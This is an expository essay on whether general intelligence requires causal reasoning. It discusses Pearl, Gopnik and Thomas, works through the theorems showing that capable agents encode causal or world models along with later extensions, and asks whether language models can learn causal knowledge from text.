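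Gopnik's views are also hard to use in support of adding causal learning to a definition of AGI, because she doesn't think there is any such thing as AGI. When Sandusky asked her how likely it was within a decade, on a scale from one to ten, she answered zero. She sees language models as cultural technologies, like writing and print, that help people pass on information. In *What Children Can Do and AI Can't*, Gopnik (2026) returns to the contrast between children and AI, using stories about a golem, a pot of stone soup and a digital child.

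### Human errors and other animals

Adults make systematic mistakes about causes. They find it especially hard to recognize when an effect needs two causes at once, as with a machine that works only when two objects of the right kind are on it. *Human Adults and LLMs as Scientists* (Precup, 2026) reports that adults did substantially better when they could choose their own tests, but still needed more tests to identify these rules than rules where one cause was enough.

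Accurate figures can also mislead people. Pearl and Mackenzie imagine a million children, 99% of whom are vaccinated against smallpox. The vaccine kills 99 of the vaccinated children, and smallpox kills 40 of the rest. Parents might well conclude that the vaccine does more harm than the disease. Under the same assumptions, smallpox would kill about 4,000 children if nobody were vaccinated.

Because people make these mistakes, it is unreasonable to demand flawless causal reasoning from a human-level system. But the mistakes don't show that people could manage without causal reasoning.

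If causal reasoning makes human intelligence general, other animals should have much less of it. Aaron Blaisdell and colleagues tested rats in 2006 with something like the barometer problem. The rats learned that a light led to a tone and also to food. They later looked for food when they heard the tone, but less often when they had produced it themselves by pressing a lever, as if they understood that the light had not caused the tone. Dominic Dwyer and colleagues argued in 2009 that pressing the lever had instead interfered with looking for food.

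Derek Penn and Daniel Povinelli reviewed the wider evidence in 2007 and concluded that animals' causal learning is too sophisticated for traditional theories of association to explain, but that experiments had not shown that animals reason about causes as humans do. The evidence is therefore consistent with a large difference between humans and other animals, but does not establish exactly what that difference is.

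Eagles took millions of years to evolve superb eyesight, whereas humans developed eyeglasses and telescopes in about a thousand years. Pearl thinks the crucial difference was the human ability to imagine alternatives. Pearl and Mackenzie point to the Lion Man, a carving about 40,000 years old that is half human and half lion, as early evidence of this ability. They admit that they can't prove this ability was what transformed human life.

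Humans reason about causes, but they also have language, skilful hands and a long childhood, and they sleep and cooperate with strangers. Humans are the only known example of general intelligence, so we can't tell which of these features are necessary for it and which are merely typical.

### Conjecture and criticism

Babylonian astronomers made more accurate predictions than their Greek rivals, according to the philosopher Stephen Toulmin, whose account Pearl uses. The Greeks had strange theories, including one in which the stars were holes in tubes of fire. But Pearl says this habit of theorising led Eratosthenes to measure the size of the Earth, and that such an experiment would never have occurred to a "Babylonian curve-fitter".

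Thomas (2025), in *Towards Error-Centric Intelligence I*, defines an AGI as a system "capable of the unbounded creation and improvement of explanatory knowledge". This definition makes causal reasoning necessary, because such knowledge has to refer to unseen mechanisms and support conclusions about interventions and counterfactuals. Thomas builds on the philosopher Karl Popper and the physicist David Deutsch, who hold that knowledge grows when people guess at explanations and then look for mistakes in them. He describes his definitions as proposed conventions rather than findings.

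Thomas also has an argument that doesn't depend on them. Observation alone can't show which of several causal structures is correct, so a learner has to propose structures and test them. To keep doing this without limit, it must be able to form hypotheses it previously couldn't express. He says language models can't do this because their architecture fixes the range of hypotheses they can represent, and training only selects among these. He compares the models to a pocket calculator, which has a fixed set of functions.

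To show that observation cannot support the new content of a hypothesis, Thomas uses a result that Popper and David Miller published in 1983. If evidence E changes the probability of hypothesis H, the change is

P(H | E) − P(H) = P(H and E) × P(not E) / P(E) − P(H and not E).

Thomas reads the first term as support for what H shares with E, and the second as a loss for the rest of H. An example makes this reading doubtful. Suppose it rains on half of all days, and 80% of rainy days are followed by another rainy day. If H is rain on both Monday and Tuesday, and E is rain on Monday, then E raises the probability of H from 40% to 80%. The second term is zero, so Thomas would count the whole increase as support for what H shares with E. But Monday's rain also raises the chance of rain on Tuesday from 50% to 80%, without guaranteeing it.

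Thomas could reply that the model already linked the two days before it rained. That is a better argument, because updating the probabilities of existing hypotheses doesn't create new ones. But a fixed range of hypotheses can still be broad. Solomonoff's method never adds a hypothesis because it starts with every possible program. A language model can also write a new theory in words or code, test it and revise it without any change to its architecture. Thomas counts added memory as a change made by engineers from outside, but human scientists also depend on notebooks and instruments that other people invented.

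Thomas thinks chatbots only appear to create knowledge, because their users ask probing questions, spot errors and keep the best answers. This happens, but it is a less convincing explanation when an AI system finds something that no person knew, such as a proof of an open conjecture. Thomas could reply that a proof isn't explanatory knowledge in his sense, since it describes no hidden mechanism, but his definition would then exclude much of what people ordinarily regard as discovery.

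### Does the causal model have to be explicit?

Pearl and Mackenzie propose a "mini-Turing test", in which a machine must answer causal questions about a simple story, such as the one about the firing squad. They argue that cheating by storing a list of answers would be impractical, because even ten yes-or-no variables allow roughly 30 million questions. By contrast, if each variable has at most two direct causes and no hidden causes link the variables, a causal model needs at most 40 probabilities, four for each variable.

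This is a good argument that a successful machine must store its information compactly and calculate its answers. But it doesn't follow that the machine must contain something like a diagram with arrows. A neural network can also be far smaller than a list of all the answers it can give, and the information about causes may be spread throughout it.

To choose actions and cope with new conditions, a system only needs to behave as if it had a causal model. The evidence from children supports no more than this, since McClelland and Thompson's network imitated some of children's inferences without a dedicated causal mechanism. Richens and Everitt's theorem formalises the argument about new conditions, and it too is about what an outsider could recover from an agent's behaviour.

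Vervoort and Nikolaev take the practical view that a system is good enough if it reliably gives the right answers about causes, whether or not it "really" reasons causally. That may be enough for explaining why a bridge fell down, but explaining the system's own actions can require more. If we ask a self-driving car why it braked, we want its answer to describe what actually made it brake, so the information behind the answer must also have guided the braking. Thomas's argument comes closest to requiring an explicit model, because a system that deliberately revises its theory of a mechanism needs to represent the theory in a form it can inspect and change.

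## Is there a proof that general agents must have a predictive or causal model?

In 1991 the roboticist Rodney Brooks argued in "Intelligence without Representation" that the world is its own best model. A robot trying to find a door, for instance, can look again instead of consulting an internal map. Brooks thought all intelligent behaviour could come from sensing and reacting in this way. Richens, Abel and colleagues (2025), in *General agents contain world models*, say later work has largely supported him, because engineers have built agents that handle many tasks without an explicit model to plan with.

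Brooks's claim is about what is necessary for performance, so refuting it requires a proof that covers every possible agent design. In 1970 Roger Conant and Ross Ashby published a theorem in a paper titled "Every good regulator of a system must be a model of that system". Richens and colleagues point out that the theorem is much weaker than this title suggests. Under the theorem's definition, a regulator that does the same thing in every situation can count as a "model".

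Two newer theorems, both from Google DeepMind, assume only that an agent performs well across a wide range of environments or goals. The first shows that the choices of an agent that handles many environments determine a causal model, and the second shows that the choices of an agent that handles many goals determine a predictive model.

### When the environment changes

Richens and Everitt consider an agent that makes one decision and receives a payoff. The payoff depends on the decision and on variables in the environment, some or all of which may be hidden from the agent. A tester then intervenes on the environment, for example by setting a variable to a fixed value or swapping its "yes" and "no". The tester can also choose between interventions by flipping a weighted coin. The agent knows what kind of change the tester has made, including any weights, but doesn't get to practice under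 it.

The proof treats the agent as an oracle that takes in a description of the change and returns the agent's policy. If the policy is the best possible under every mixture of interventions, an outsider who knows the payoffs can work out the causal graph and all its probabilities for the variables that affect the payoff.

For example, suppose an engineer has to decide whether to send a repair crew to a distant machine, which may have a blocked filter, an overheated motor or both. Compared with doing nothing, sending the crew gains 3 if both parts are faulty and 2 if only the motor is. It loses 1 if only the filter is faulty and 2 if nothing is wrong.

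Suppose the tester blocks the filter and the engineer sends the crew. This shows only that the average gain, G, is positive. To measure G, the tester mixes this change with one whose result is already known. With probability q, the tester blocks the filter and leaves the motor alone, and otherwise repairs both parts, in which case sending the crew loses 2. The engineer knows q but not which of the two happened. When q is high it is best to send the crew, and when q is low it is best not to. If the decision flips at q = 0.5, the two options must be equally good there:

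0.5 × G − 0.5 × 2 = 0, so G = 2.

With the filter blocked, sending the crew gains 3 if the motor is hot and loses 1 if it isn't. An average gain of 2 therefore means that the motor overheats 75% of the time. The tester repeats this for the other changes:

| Change | Mixed with | Decision flips at q = | What this reveals |
|---|---|---|---|
| Block the filter | Repairing both parts | 0.50 | Motor is hot 75% of the time |
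| Clear the filter | Breaking both parts | 0.75 | Motor is hot 25% of the time |
| Overheat the motor | Repairing both parts | 0.44 | Filter is blocked 50% of the time |
| Cool the motor | Breaking both parts | 0.67 | Filter is blocked 50% of the time |

Changing the filter affects the motor, but changing the motor does not affect the filter, so the filter is the cause. The tester learned this just by watching whether the engineer sends a crew.

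With more variables, the procedure starts from those that affect the payoff directly and works back to their causes. At each step, it changes one variable at a time and holds the others fixed. If changing A then alters the probability of B, A is a direct cause of B.

The result has exceptions, but they require finely tuned parameters. For example, if one variable affects only how widely another varies, and the payoff depends only on the average, no decision will reveal the link. The result is a counterpart to the causal hierarchy theorem, which shows that passive records do not determine what interventions would do. The best decisions under a rich enough set of interventions almost always determine this.

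Real agents make mistakes, so Richens and Everitt also cover agents with limited regret, whose decisions are worse than the best ones by at most a certain amount. Suppose the engineer may lose up to 0.2 on average. The first flip could then come anywhere between q = 0.45 and q = 0.55, and the tester could conclude only that a blocked filter makes the motor overheat between 66% and 86% of the time. When the regret is small, the error grows roughly in proportion to it. Weak causal links may disappear from the recovered graph, but the procedure never adds a false one.

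Richens and Everitt tested the method on 1,000 randomly generated environments, each with two hidden yes-or-no variables, one of which caused the other. They simulated an imperfect agent by having it choose at random whenever the worse decision was within the permitted regret. Even when the permitted regret was 30% of the difference between the two decisions' payoffs, the method found the right direction of causation about 90% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing.

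They also prove the converse, that an approximately correct causal model is enough to find decisions with low regret under these changes. So being able to cope with all the changes is equivalent to having the causal information. This limits what training can achieve. Passive records of the two coins that usually agree can't guarantee that an agent, however well designed, will bet well after somebody turns one over.

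The theorem is an equivalence, so it may not persuade a sceptic. Someone who doubts that general intelligence needs a causal model can also doubt that it needs near-perfect decisions under every intervention on every relevant variable. Richens and colleagues warn of a similar circularity in research on the insides of neural networks, writing that assuming an agent behaves well under interventions is "tantamount to assuming the agent has a causal world model". Richens and Everitt's theorem is still informative, because it isn't obvious that one yes-or-no decision could reveal the relations among variables that neither the agent nor the tester observes.

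### When the goals change

The second theorem is about an agent that is given many different goals in one fixed environment. Richens and colleagues assume that the environment has a finite number of states, and that taking a given action in a given state leads to each possible next state with a fixed probability. They call a table of these probabilities a world model, because it is enough to simulate the environment.

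A goal is a sequence of sub-goals, and its depth is the number of sub-goals. A goal can include alternatives. Richens and colleagues give the example of a maintenance robot that must either repair a machine, step by step, or find an engineer and report the fault. An agent has a failure rate of at most d if, for every goal of depth n or less, its chance of success is at least (1 − d) times that of the best possible agent. If the best possible agent would succeed 80% of the time, an agent with d = 0.5 must succeed at least 40% of the time.

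Suppose we want to know how likely a machine is to start when the robot presses a button. We can give the robot this either-or goal:

- raise the left arm, then press the button ten times and get at most k starts; or
- raise the right arm, then press the button ten times and get more than k starts.

The robot's first movement commits it to one option and reveals which one it is pursuing. If the machine starts 70% of the time, the chance of more than six starts out of ten is 65%, so at k = 6 a perfect robot raises its right arm. At k = 7, the chance of at most seven starts is 62%, so it raises its left. We can infer from the switch at k = 7 that P is about 0.7, before the robot has pressed the button.

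A robot with a failure rate of 0.5 can choose the less likely option if it is at least half as likely as the other. It might switch at six, seven or eight, so we would know only that P is roughly between 0.6 and 0.8. Asking about more attempts makes the estimate more precise. Each attempt adds two sub-goals, one for pressing the button and one for the result, and the arm movement adds another, so N attempts make a goal of depth 2N + 1. Richens and colleagues prove that the error is at most

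√(2P(1 − P) / ((n − 1)(1 − d))).

For a perfect agent, this is the standard deviation of the share of successes in N attempts. Some values are:

| True probability P | Depth n | Failure rate d | Largest possible error |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 2 | 0 | 0.71 |
| 0.5 | 51 | 0 | 0.10 |
| 0.5 | 51 | 0.5 | 0.14 |
| 0.5 | 5,001 | 0.99 | 0.10 |
| 0.01 | 51 | 0 | 0.02 |

The first row is uninformative because any guess between 0 and 1 is within 0.5 of P when P is 0.5. In the fourth row, the agent may do only 1% as well as the best possible agent, but its choices still determine P to within 0.1 because its goals are so long. The theorem guarantees little about rare events. In the last row, an error of 0.02 is twice the true probability, so an agent could satisfy the theorem and still treat a 1% risk as if it didn't exist.

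The theorem holds regardless of how developers built or trained the agent. Older results in decision theory, such as Leonard Savage's, attribute beliefs to any agent whose choices are consistent enough, but those beliefs may be false. Richens and colleagues assume that the agent succeeds rather than that its choices are consistent, so they recover the environment's true probabilities. If the agent does well only by its own estimate, the same procedure recovers the probabilities it treats as true.

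By contrast, Richens and colleagues prove that an agent that cares only about the next step can act perfectly without containing any information about how likely each action is to produce a given outcome. Suppose two buttons are equally likely to turn on a lamp. An agent that always presses the left one is doing as well as possible, whether the chance is 1% or 99%, so we can't infer the probability from its choice. Brooks could therefore still be right about some creatures, since one that only needs to pick the best immediate reaction can manage without a world model.

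To test the extraction method, Richens and colleagues generated an environment with 20 states and 5 actions and trained agents on between 500 and 10,000 steps of random behaviour. They used a simpler version of the method, in which the agent chooses between runs of successes and runs of failures. For agents with 10,000 steps of experience, the average error fell from 0.066 with goals of nominal depth 10 to 0.031 with depth 600. With only 500 steps, it fell only from 0.171 to 0.155, presumably because the agents' knowledge was poor and deeper goals couldn't improve it.

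Every agent failed completely on some goals, which violated the theorem's assumption about failure rates. The method still worked, so the assumption may be stricter than necessary. But Richens and colleagues had built these agents to learn an explicit model and plan with it. The experiment shows that an outsider can recover a model from an agent's choices alone, though it does not test whether agents built without a model acquire one.

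### Relaxing the assumptions

Both proofs make assumptions that few real agents satisfy, and researchers have since removed some of them.

Richens and Everitt assumed that the agent's decision doesn't change the variables that affect its payoff. This is true of a program that labels X-rays, but not of most robots, whose actions change the situation they face next. They expected their result to extend to such cases, and *Planning under Distribution Shifts with Causal POMDPs* (2026) cites a follow-up paper with this result in its title, "Agents robust to distribution shifts learn causal world models even under mediation". The 2026 paper is about how to use such a model. Its planner treats an unknown change as an intervention and tracks which change has probably happened, along with the state of the world.

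Richens and colleagues assumed that the agent sees the complete state of its environment and never chooses at random. *General Agents Contain World Models, even under Partial Observability and Stochasticity* (Cifuentes, 2026) drops both assumptions. Random choice matters because it can sometimes replace understanding. For example, a randomised test can tell whether a number is prime using simpler mathematics than the standard efficient test without randomness. Cifuentes proves that a randomising agent's choices still determine the world model if its failure rate is below one half. The method fails at one half because the agent could toss a fair coin for every either-or goal, and its choices would then reveal nothing about the environment.

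The guarantee for these agents is weaker. For P = 0.5 and goals of depth 51, his formula gives a maximum error of about 0.18 for a perfect agent, compared with 0.10 under the stronger guarantee. At a failure rate of 0.4, the maximum error is about 0.28, compared with 0.13.

He also shows that much simpler goals are enough if the agent doesn't randomise. We can offer the agent a choice between a run of successes and a run of failures. If P is 0.3, a perfect agent will prefer three failures in a row (34%) to one success (30%), but one success to four failures in a row (24%). We can infer from those two choices that P is between about 0.28 and 0.32.

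As he points out, his extension to agents that can't see everything holds even if every state looks the same to the agent, which is odd. In the proof, the agent can achieve its goals by moving at random until it happens to press the button often enough. It needs to know P only for its first move, when it chooses between the two options. The goals refer to states it can't see, so it may succeed without ever finding out that it has. If the goals referred only to what the agent observes, a blind agent could be optimal without knowing anything about its environment. The result might also fail if the agent were penalized for taking too long, since moving at random is slow.

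Nayebi deals with hidden states by having the agent bet on what it will observe. He also assumes only that the agent does well on average, whereas Richens and colleagues need a guarantee for every goal in the test. Suppose an agent can bet for or against an outcome with an 80% chance. If it bets the wrong way 4% of the time, it wins 77.6% of its bets instead of 80%, which is 3% fewer wins. So an agent that falls short by no more than 3% on such bets must bet the right way at least 96% of the time. Bets on outcomes with a 51% chance are much less informative, because an agent that always bet the wrong way would still have only about 4% fewer wins.

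These bets show only whether a probability is above or below 50%. To find its value, Nayebi lets the agent choose between betting on the outcome and entering a lottery with a known chance of winning. An agent that chooses a 70% lottery over the bet, but chooses the bet over a 60% lottery, must be treating the outcome as between 60% and 70% likely.

Nayebi also proves that some agents need memory. For example, the second and fifth floors of a building might look identical from the lift, and a robot might have to bet on whether there is a kitchen round the corner. If only the second floor has one, the robot will lose some bets unless it remembers which floor it is on. But if no bet depends on the floor, the theorem doesn't require it to remember. Nayebi concludes that what an agent must represent depends on the tasks used to test it.

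Lu, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *World Models in Pieces*, challenge the assumption that an agent can have the same failure rate on goals of every depth. They prove that this is impossible for an imperfect agent that never randomises and whose choices depend only on its goal and the current state. For any failure rate below 100%, the agent does worse on some goal, possibly a very long one, because small errors add up. For example, if a goal requires 500 steps in a row, and the agent is 1% less likely than the best possible agent to succeed at each step, its chance of achieving the goal is less than 1% of the best agent's.

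Agents of this kind can't keep d fixed as goals get longer. This undermines reading the formula from Richens and colleagues to mean that even a mediocre agent must have a nearly perfect model. That reading assumes d stays fixed below 1, in which case the error shrinks to zero as goals get longer.

Lu and colleagues therefore test an agent's knowledge of one transition at a time. An agent that shops online may need to know exactly what happens when it submits an order, but not what happens when it clicks on an advert. For an agent with a failure rate below one half on goals about a particular transition, they prove that the error is at most

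1 / (2(n + 1)(1 − 2d)) + d × P(1 − P) / (1 − 2d).

If P is 0.5 and n is 50, the bound is about 0.01 for a perfect agent and 0.04 for one with a failure rate of 0.1. Longer goals reduce only the first term, so at that failure rate the bound never falls below about 0.03. The procedure also compares the agent's choices with a reference value for P, so it can check an agent's model of a transition only if the tester already knows P.

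*Calculating Mutual Information between a Reward Maximizer and its Environment* (2026) finds that an optimal policy for a single task contains n log₂ m bits of information about the environment, where n is now the number of states and m is the number of actions in each. There are mⁿ ways to assign an action to every state. If each is equally likely to be the best before we know anything about the environment, learning which one is best gives us log₂(mⁿ) = n log₂ m bits.

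In an environment with 20 states and 5 actions, that is about 46 bits. A full world model of the environment Richens and colleagues simulated has up to 400 independent probabilities, so 46 bits provide only about a tenth of a bit for each. An agent that is perfect at one task may therefore contain very little of the model. Having to achieve a variety of goals is what forces an agent to contain the rest.

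### Many goals require less than many environments

The theorem about goals does not imply the one about environments. Richens and colleagues explain that an agent can handle every goal in a fixed environment without knowing how variables that change at the same time affect each other.

Suppose a robot can press a button that tosses the two coins that usually agree. To plan for any goal about the coins, such as getting two heads, it needs only the probability of each result. Two heads come up 45% of the time, whether the first coin controls the second or the second controls the first. If somebody glues the first coin down with heads showing, the robot can't work out how the second is likely to land without knowing which controls which. So a robot can be fully competent at every goal in the original environment without having the causal knowledge it needs in the altered one.

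Still, a world model in this sense contains some causal information, because it predicts the results of the agent's own actions. Nayebi shows that his procedure approximately recovers the probabilities of these results under intervention, provided that the agent choosing an action is equivalent to the action being set from outside. The goal theorem therefore supports the view that general agents need to predict what their actions will do, but not Pearl's stronger view that they need a model of how the rest of the world works.

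### Encoded information and used information

Richens and colleagues write that their theorem leaves "no model-free path to general agents". This is true if a "model" means information that an outsider could recover from the agent's choices. But engineers usually call an agent "model-free" when its designers haven't given it a separate model to plan with, and the theorem doesn't rule out training a general agent that way. It implies only that a successfully trained agent's policy will contain the information. Richens and colleagues say they have proved that the model exists in the policy, not that the agent uses it for planning.

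A table could list the best first move for every either-or goal about the machine's start button. Anyone reading down the table could work out P from the point where the answer changes from "right" to "left". The table would pass the test without simulating anything or using a stored probability.

Like Pearl and Mackenzie's list of answers to causal questions, a table covering all possible goals would be impractically large. Cifuentes notes that the number of goals grows doubly exponentially with depth. For an environment with two states and two actions, his count implies at least 2²⁵⁶ goals of depth two, or about 10⁷⁷, although many would be different ways of writing the same goal. A real agent that handled most of them would need a more compact method, such as calculating its answers from a world model. But the proof uses only a small set of goals, which a table could cover.

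An example from Richens and Everitt shows an even wider gap between what an observer can learn from an agent's behaviour and what the agent knows. A doctor decides whether to give painkillers to patients who may have either of two diseases. After each change to the patients, such as a cure for one disease, the doctor tries both options at random and keeps the one that works better. By comparing the doctor's final choices after many different changes, an observer could work out which disease causes the other. The doctor need not know this, and could have learned what to do in each case separately.

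The doctor's method works only if there is time to experiment after each change. Richens and Everitt mainly consider agents that must choose well immediately, which must already have the information in some form. But a general agent can often look around and try things before it commits to a choice, which is roughly what Brooks recommended. An agent that is good at learning about new environments might therefore start with much less causal knowledge than the theorem requires.

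Brooks's view is therefore partly compatible with the theorems. He denied that intelligent behaviour needs explicit internal representations, and a policy can contain all the information in a world model without having a part that represents the world. But if his slogan means that an agent can achieve long and varied goals without acquiring the information in a world model, the theorem of Richens and colleagues refutes it for the environments they consider.

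### Does any real system meet the conditions?

No deployed system is known to meet either theorem's conditions in full. The goal theorem requires an environment with finitely many states and fixed probabilities of moving between them, in which the agent can always reach any state from any other. The proof needs this last condition because the agent must be able to repeat the same action as often as the goal requires. Irreversible events, such as breaking a vase or killing a patient, violate it. The environment theorem requires good decisions under interventions on every variable that affects the payoff, and nobody could list all those variables for a task like running a company.

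Checking the conditions would also be hard. Even the simulated environment with 20 states and 5 actions has 2,000 combinations of state, action and result, and each needs its own series of questions. A real office or kitchen has far more. To work out the failure rate, a tester would also need to know the best possible agent's chance of success, which usually requires already knowing the environment's probabilities.

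People make systematic mistakes about causes, so they don't meet the conditions either. A system can therefore be generally intelligent while falling well short of what the theorems assume.

An agent that is competent in only some situations probably still needs some knowledge of how its environment works. Richens and Everitt expect that an agent which copes with fewer kinds of change will have learned only some of the causal relations, and Lu and colleagues' results for single transitions suggest something similar for prediction. An agent that reliably gets parcels delivered must have, in some form, information about what happens when it submits an order, even if it is wrong about nearly everything else.

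## Can a language model acquire causal knowledge from text alone?

A language model learns to predict text that people wrote, and it doesn't act on the world while it learns. If two coins usually agree, no number of passive records can show which one controls the other. *Passive learning of active causal strategies in agents and language models* (Lampinen, Chan and colleagues, 2023) quotes a passage in which Pearl extends this point to machine learning in general. He argued that a system stays at the level of association as long as it only optimises some property of the observed data, whatever that property is. Accuracy at predicting the next word is such a property, so his argument applies to a language model trained only to predict text.

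Critics of this argument reply that a library differs from a table of coin tosses because people write down what they did and what happened next. Much of the text therefore already contains the results of interventions.

### Text that reports experiments

Some text describes interventions. For example, a cook writes that her sauce curdled when she added lemon juice, or a medical journal reports that patients randomly assigned to a drug lived longer than those who weren't. Other text describes counterfactuals, such as a judge's statement that a pedestrian would have survived if the driver had braked. A network that has to predict how such sentences end will do better if it has information about what lemon juice, the drug and braking do.

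The coins show how this changes the training penalty. Suppose Y controls X, and they agree 90% of the time. Some sentences in the training text begin "X landed heads, and Y was", and others begin "Somebody turned X to heads, and Y was". The right probabilities for "heads" are 0.9 after the first and 0.5 after the second. If the two sentences are equally common, a network that gives these probabilities has an average penalty of 0.51 on the last word. A network that ignores how X came to be heads must give the same probability after both. Its best choice is 0.7, which has an average penalty of 0.61, so training favors a network that distinguishes seeing that X is heads from setting X to heads.

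However, if only one sentence in a hundred reports an intervention, the advantage falls from 0.10 to 0.005, and a network may learn many other things first.

*Active Causal Experimentalist (ACE)*, a 2026 paper about a language model that plans experiments, makes the same argument about scientific writing. Its example is three oscillators in a row, each linked to the next. The outer two move together, but a textbook will explain that clamping the middle one breaks their correlation. That sentence describes the effect of an intervention. Such sentences match the real causes because the people who wrote them understood the system.

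Pietsch (2026), in *Words as Difference Makers*, makes the bolder claim that training on text itself resembles experimenting. Experimenters use the method of difference, in which they change one circumstance, keep the rest the same and see whether the result changes. A network trains on vast numbers of passages from different contexts and learns which differences between them affect the next word. Pietsch concludes that it picks up the causal structure in the text, and that this structure matches the world's if the texts are well chosen.

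That last condition matters a great deal. If we change "high" to "low" in "the barometer is high, so tomorrow will be", the likely next word changes from "dry" to "wet", but changing the barometer's reading would not change the weather. An experimenter also chooses what to vary, whereas a network learns only from the variations that writers happened to produce. The claim that some text contains reports of experiments is more convincing than the claim that reading is a kind of experiment.

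### What Pearl changed his mind about

Pearl accepted much of this in 2023, after the release of ChatGPT and GPT-4. In *Judea Pearl, AI, and Causality*, Mackenzie (2023) asked him whether AI programs were still stuck at the level of association, as the two had written in *The Book of Why*. Pearl answered that the restrictions "do not hold anymore because the data is text", which may contain information about interventions and counterfactuals. He admitted he had overlooked the possibility that a program could cite that information without having dealt with the underlying data.

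The causal hierarchy theorem still holds, because a written report of an experiment isn't a passive record of the variables it describes. But Pearl no longer applies the theorem to language models. *At 87, Pearl is still able to change his mind*, a post on the forum LessWrong, welcomes the change. Its author had already argued that a powerful enough learner could learn about causality from data that describe people's decisions and their outcomes.

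Pearl had also tried ChatGPT on his firing squad puzzle, asking what would have happened to the dead prisoner if the first rifleman had not fired. Its first answers digressed, for instance into the dangers of shooting people. After more prompting, it gave a correct explanation of why the prisoner would still be dead, which Pearl graded A+. But Pearl insisted that the program had no causal model. He said you would have to prompt it again for a problem about inoculations with the same structure.

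Neither the success nor the criticism is strong evidence. Pearl had published the puzzle many years earlier, so the program may have partly repeated a published answer. Its best answer also began by referring to "additional information" about when the soldiers fire, so the prompts had probably supplied some of the reasoning. As for the criticism, Pearl described no test in which the program failed to carry its answer over to inoculations.

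In January 2026 Pearl returned to the subject in *AI and the New Face of Antisemitism*, an episode of Making Sense with Sam Harris. He said that language models "summarize world models, authored by people like you and me", and don't discover those models from data. He called them a step, but he didn't think that more data and larger networks would lead to AGI. In his hospital example, a language model learns about a treatment from the interpretation of doctors, who already understand the disease, rather than from the measurements. When Harris asked whether one could simply put in the data too, Pearl replied that you can't get causation from correlation.

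This is consistent with what he told Mackenzie, since a program that cites causal information and one that summarises it both depend on the people who discovered it. But his answer about the hospital data applies to people as well as language models. A doctor who had only the records of the 1,000 patients, without the severity of their illness, couldn't tell whether the treatment worked either. In practice she would do better, because she knows that doctors give some treatments mainly to the sickest patients and would ask how ill these patients were. A language model could get that background knowledge from medical textbooks. Text and measurements together may therefore answer a question that the measurements alone can't.

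### Causal parrots

Zečević, Willig and colleagues (2023), in *Causal Parrots*, also think that text provides a "loop hole" in the theorem. Causal inference needs assumptions as well as observations, but text can state the assumptions, so a system trained on it can observe them too. For example, you could learn that it gets colder as you go up a mountain by reading an encyclopedia. You could also collect altitudes and temperatures from many places and use a causal discovery algorithm to infer which affects which. Both methods give the same answer, but Zečević and colleagues draw the harsher conclusion that only learning from the measurements seems to amount to understanding.

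They make this precise with an example about chocolate. Countries that eat more of it have more Nobel laureates per head (the correlation is 0.79), presumably because rich countries have more of both. In a simplified version, three fair coins decide everything. A country is rich if the first coin lands heads. It eats a lot of chocolate if it is rich and the second coin lands heads, and it has many laureates if it is rich and the third does. Then

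P(many laureates) = 1/4

P(many laureates | much chocolate) = 1/2

P(many laureates | do(much chocolate)) = 1/4.

Data on chocolate and laureates would give us the first two numbers but not the third. Now suppose we also have a collection of statements about causes, including one that wealth affects both and neither affects the other. By reading it, we learn that handing out chocolate would leave the number of laureates unchanged, so the third number must equal the first. Zečević and colleagues call the model that generates such statements a "meta" causal model, because we can answer questions about interventions in another model by passively observing this one.

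They conjecture that this accounts for all of a language model's success with causal questions. Text about chocolate and Nobel prizes often mentions that wealth explains both, so the question and the causal fact are correlated in the text. The model learns this correlation because doing so reduces its training error. On this view, it answers correctly only because the fact was in its training data. It will learn false claims in the same way, which would explain why it is sometimes right and sometimes wrong.

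Proving the conjecture would require identifying where the causal facts in the training text came from, showing that repeating them is the best way to reduce training error, and showing that models do repeat them. Zečević and colleagues considered the first two steps infeasible or at least extremely difficult, so they tested only how well models answer causal questions. But we would also expect correct answers from a model that can reason, and the conjecture allows for wrong ones. Their results therefore can't show that models succeed only by repeating facts.

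One of their own tests is hard to explain that way. They described chains of causes between invented things, such as a "quab" and a "blaong", and asked whether one caused another. GPT-4 answered all six questions correctly. It can't have been repeating a fact about quabs, so it must have used the statements in the question. A defender of the conjecture could point out that arguments of the form "A causes B, B causes C, so A causes C" are common in text, but a system that has learned a general rule from examples and can apply it to new words is doing more than repeating what it has read.

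The networks' internal activity also provides some evidence. *Latent Causal Probing* (2024) studied language models trained on text about moving around a simulated grid. The researchers knew exactly what process had generated the text, and they found good evidence that the models internally represented hidden factors in that process, much as Othello-GPT represented the board.

### Learning to experiment by watching others

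A model that finishes training without knowing some causal fact might still have learned how to discover it. Lampinen and colleagues compare this to learning science from a textbook about earlier experiments and then successfully running new ones.

They begin with a formal argument about a learner that has records of an expert working on many different systems of variables. With each system, the expert first sets every variable in turn and watches what changes, then uses the results to reach a goal. The first stage is easy to copy because the sequence of actions is always the same. When the learner repeats it on an unfamiliar system, it gets all the information it needs to work out which variables affect which. It could then, in principle, use this information as the expert did.

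For example, a system might learn from many accounts of people turning one coin over and checking another. It could then turn over each of two new coins to discover which controls the other, although nobody had written about that pair. The system gets the missing information from its own interventions, so this is consistent with the causal hierarchy theorem. The formal argument assumes that there are no causal loops and that the learner can intervene when it is in use. It shows that such learning is possible, but not that a real network will learn this way.

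Lampinen and colleagues tested this by training agents on systems of five variables, A to E, with new causal links in every round. An agent had five steps to experiment, then had to make one particular variable as large as possible. It learned only by imitating an expert's recorded actions. In training, D never affected E, even indirectly, though the two might be correlated. In the test rounds, E depended mainly on D or on a variable that acted through D.

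The agents still earned close to the maximum reward. Their choices matched the expert's much more closely than they matched any of four crude strategies that might also have done fairly well, such as repeating whichever action had produced the highest value or going by correlations. A further experiment confirmed that the agents had to intervene on the new system during the test, not just observe it.

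A harder version had ten variables, and a signal marked the five that mattered. The agents learned to test each marked variable once and leave the others alone, even for sets of variables they had never seen marked together.

Explanations were important in a more complicated simulated world, where objects differed in colour, shape and texture. The agent got a reward for picking up the odd one out, but only one of the three properties counted in each round. It could use a magic wand to give an object a unique colour, for example, and then pick it up to see whether colour counted. During training, the agent also had to predict short explanations of what had happened, such as that the object was correct because it was uniquely square. Agents without this extra task learned less easily.

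Lampinen and colleagues then trained agents on examples in which the rewarded object was always unique in colour, shape and texture at once, so the agents could not infer from the rewards which property caused them. Agents that had learned to predict explanations about shape later chose objects by shape, and those with explanations about texture chose by texture. The result is relevant to language models because their training text is full of explanations. It also suggests that wrong explanations would mislead a learner just as effectively.

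Finally, they put the task into words for Chinchilla, a language model with 70 billion adjustable numbers, trained only to predict text, without later feedback. The prompt contained four worked examples in which the property that mattered was always one of the same two, such as colour or shape, while in the test it was a third. Chinchilla succeeded on the third property only when the examples included explanations or step-by-step reasoning. The researchers had selected the examples that worked best on the two familiar properties, so the result shows what the model could do with a good prompt, not how it would usually behave.

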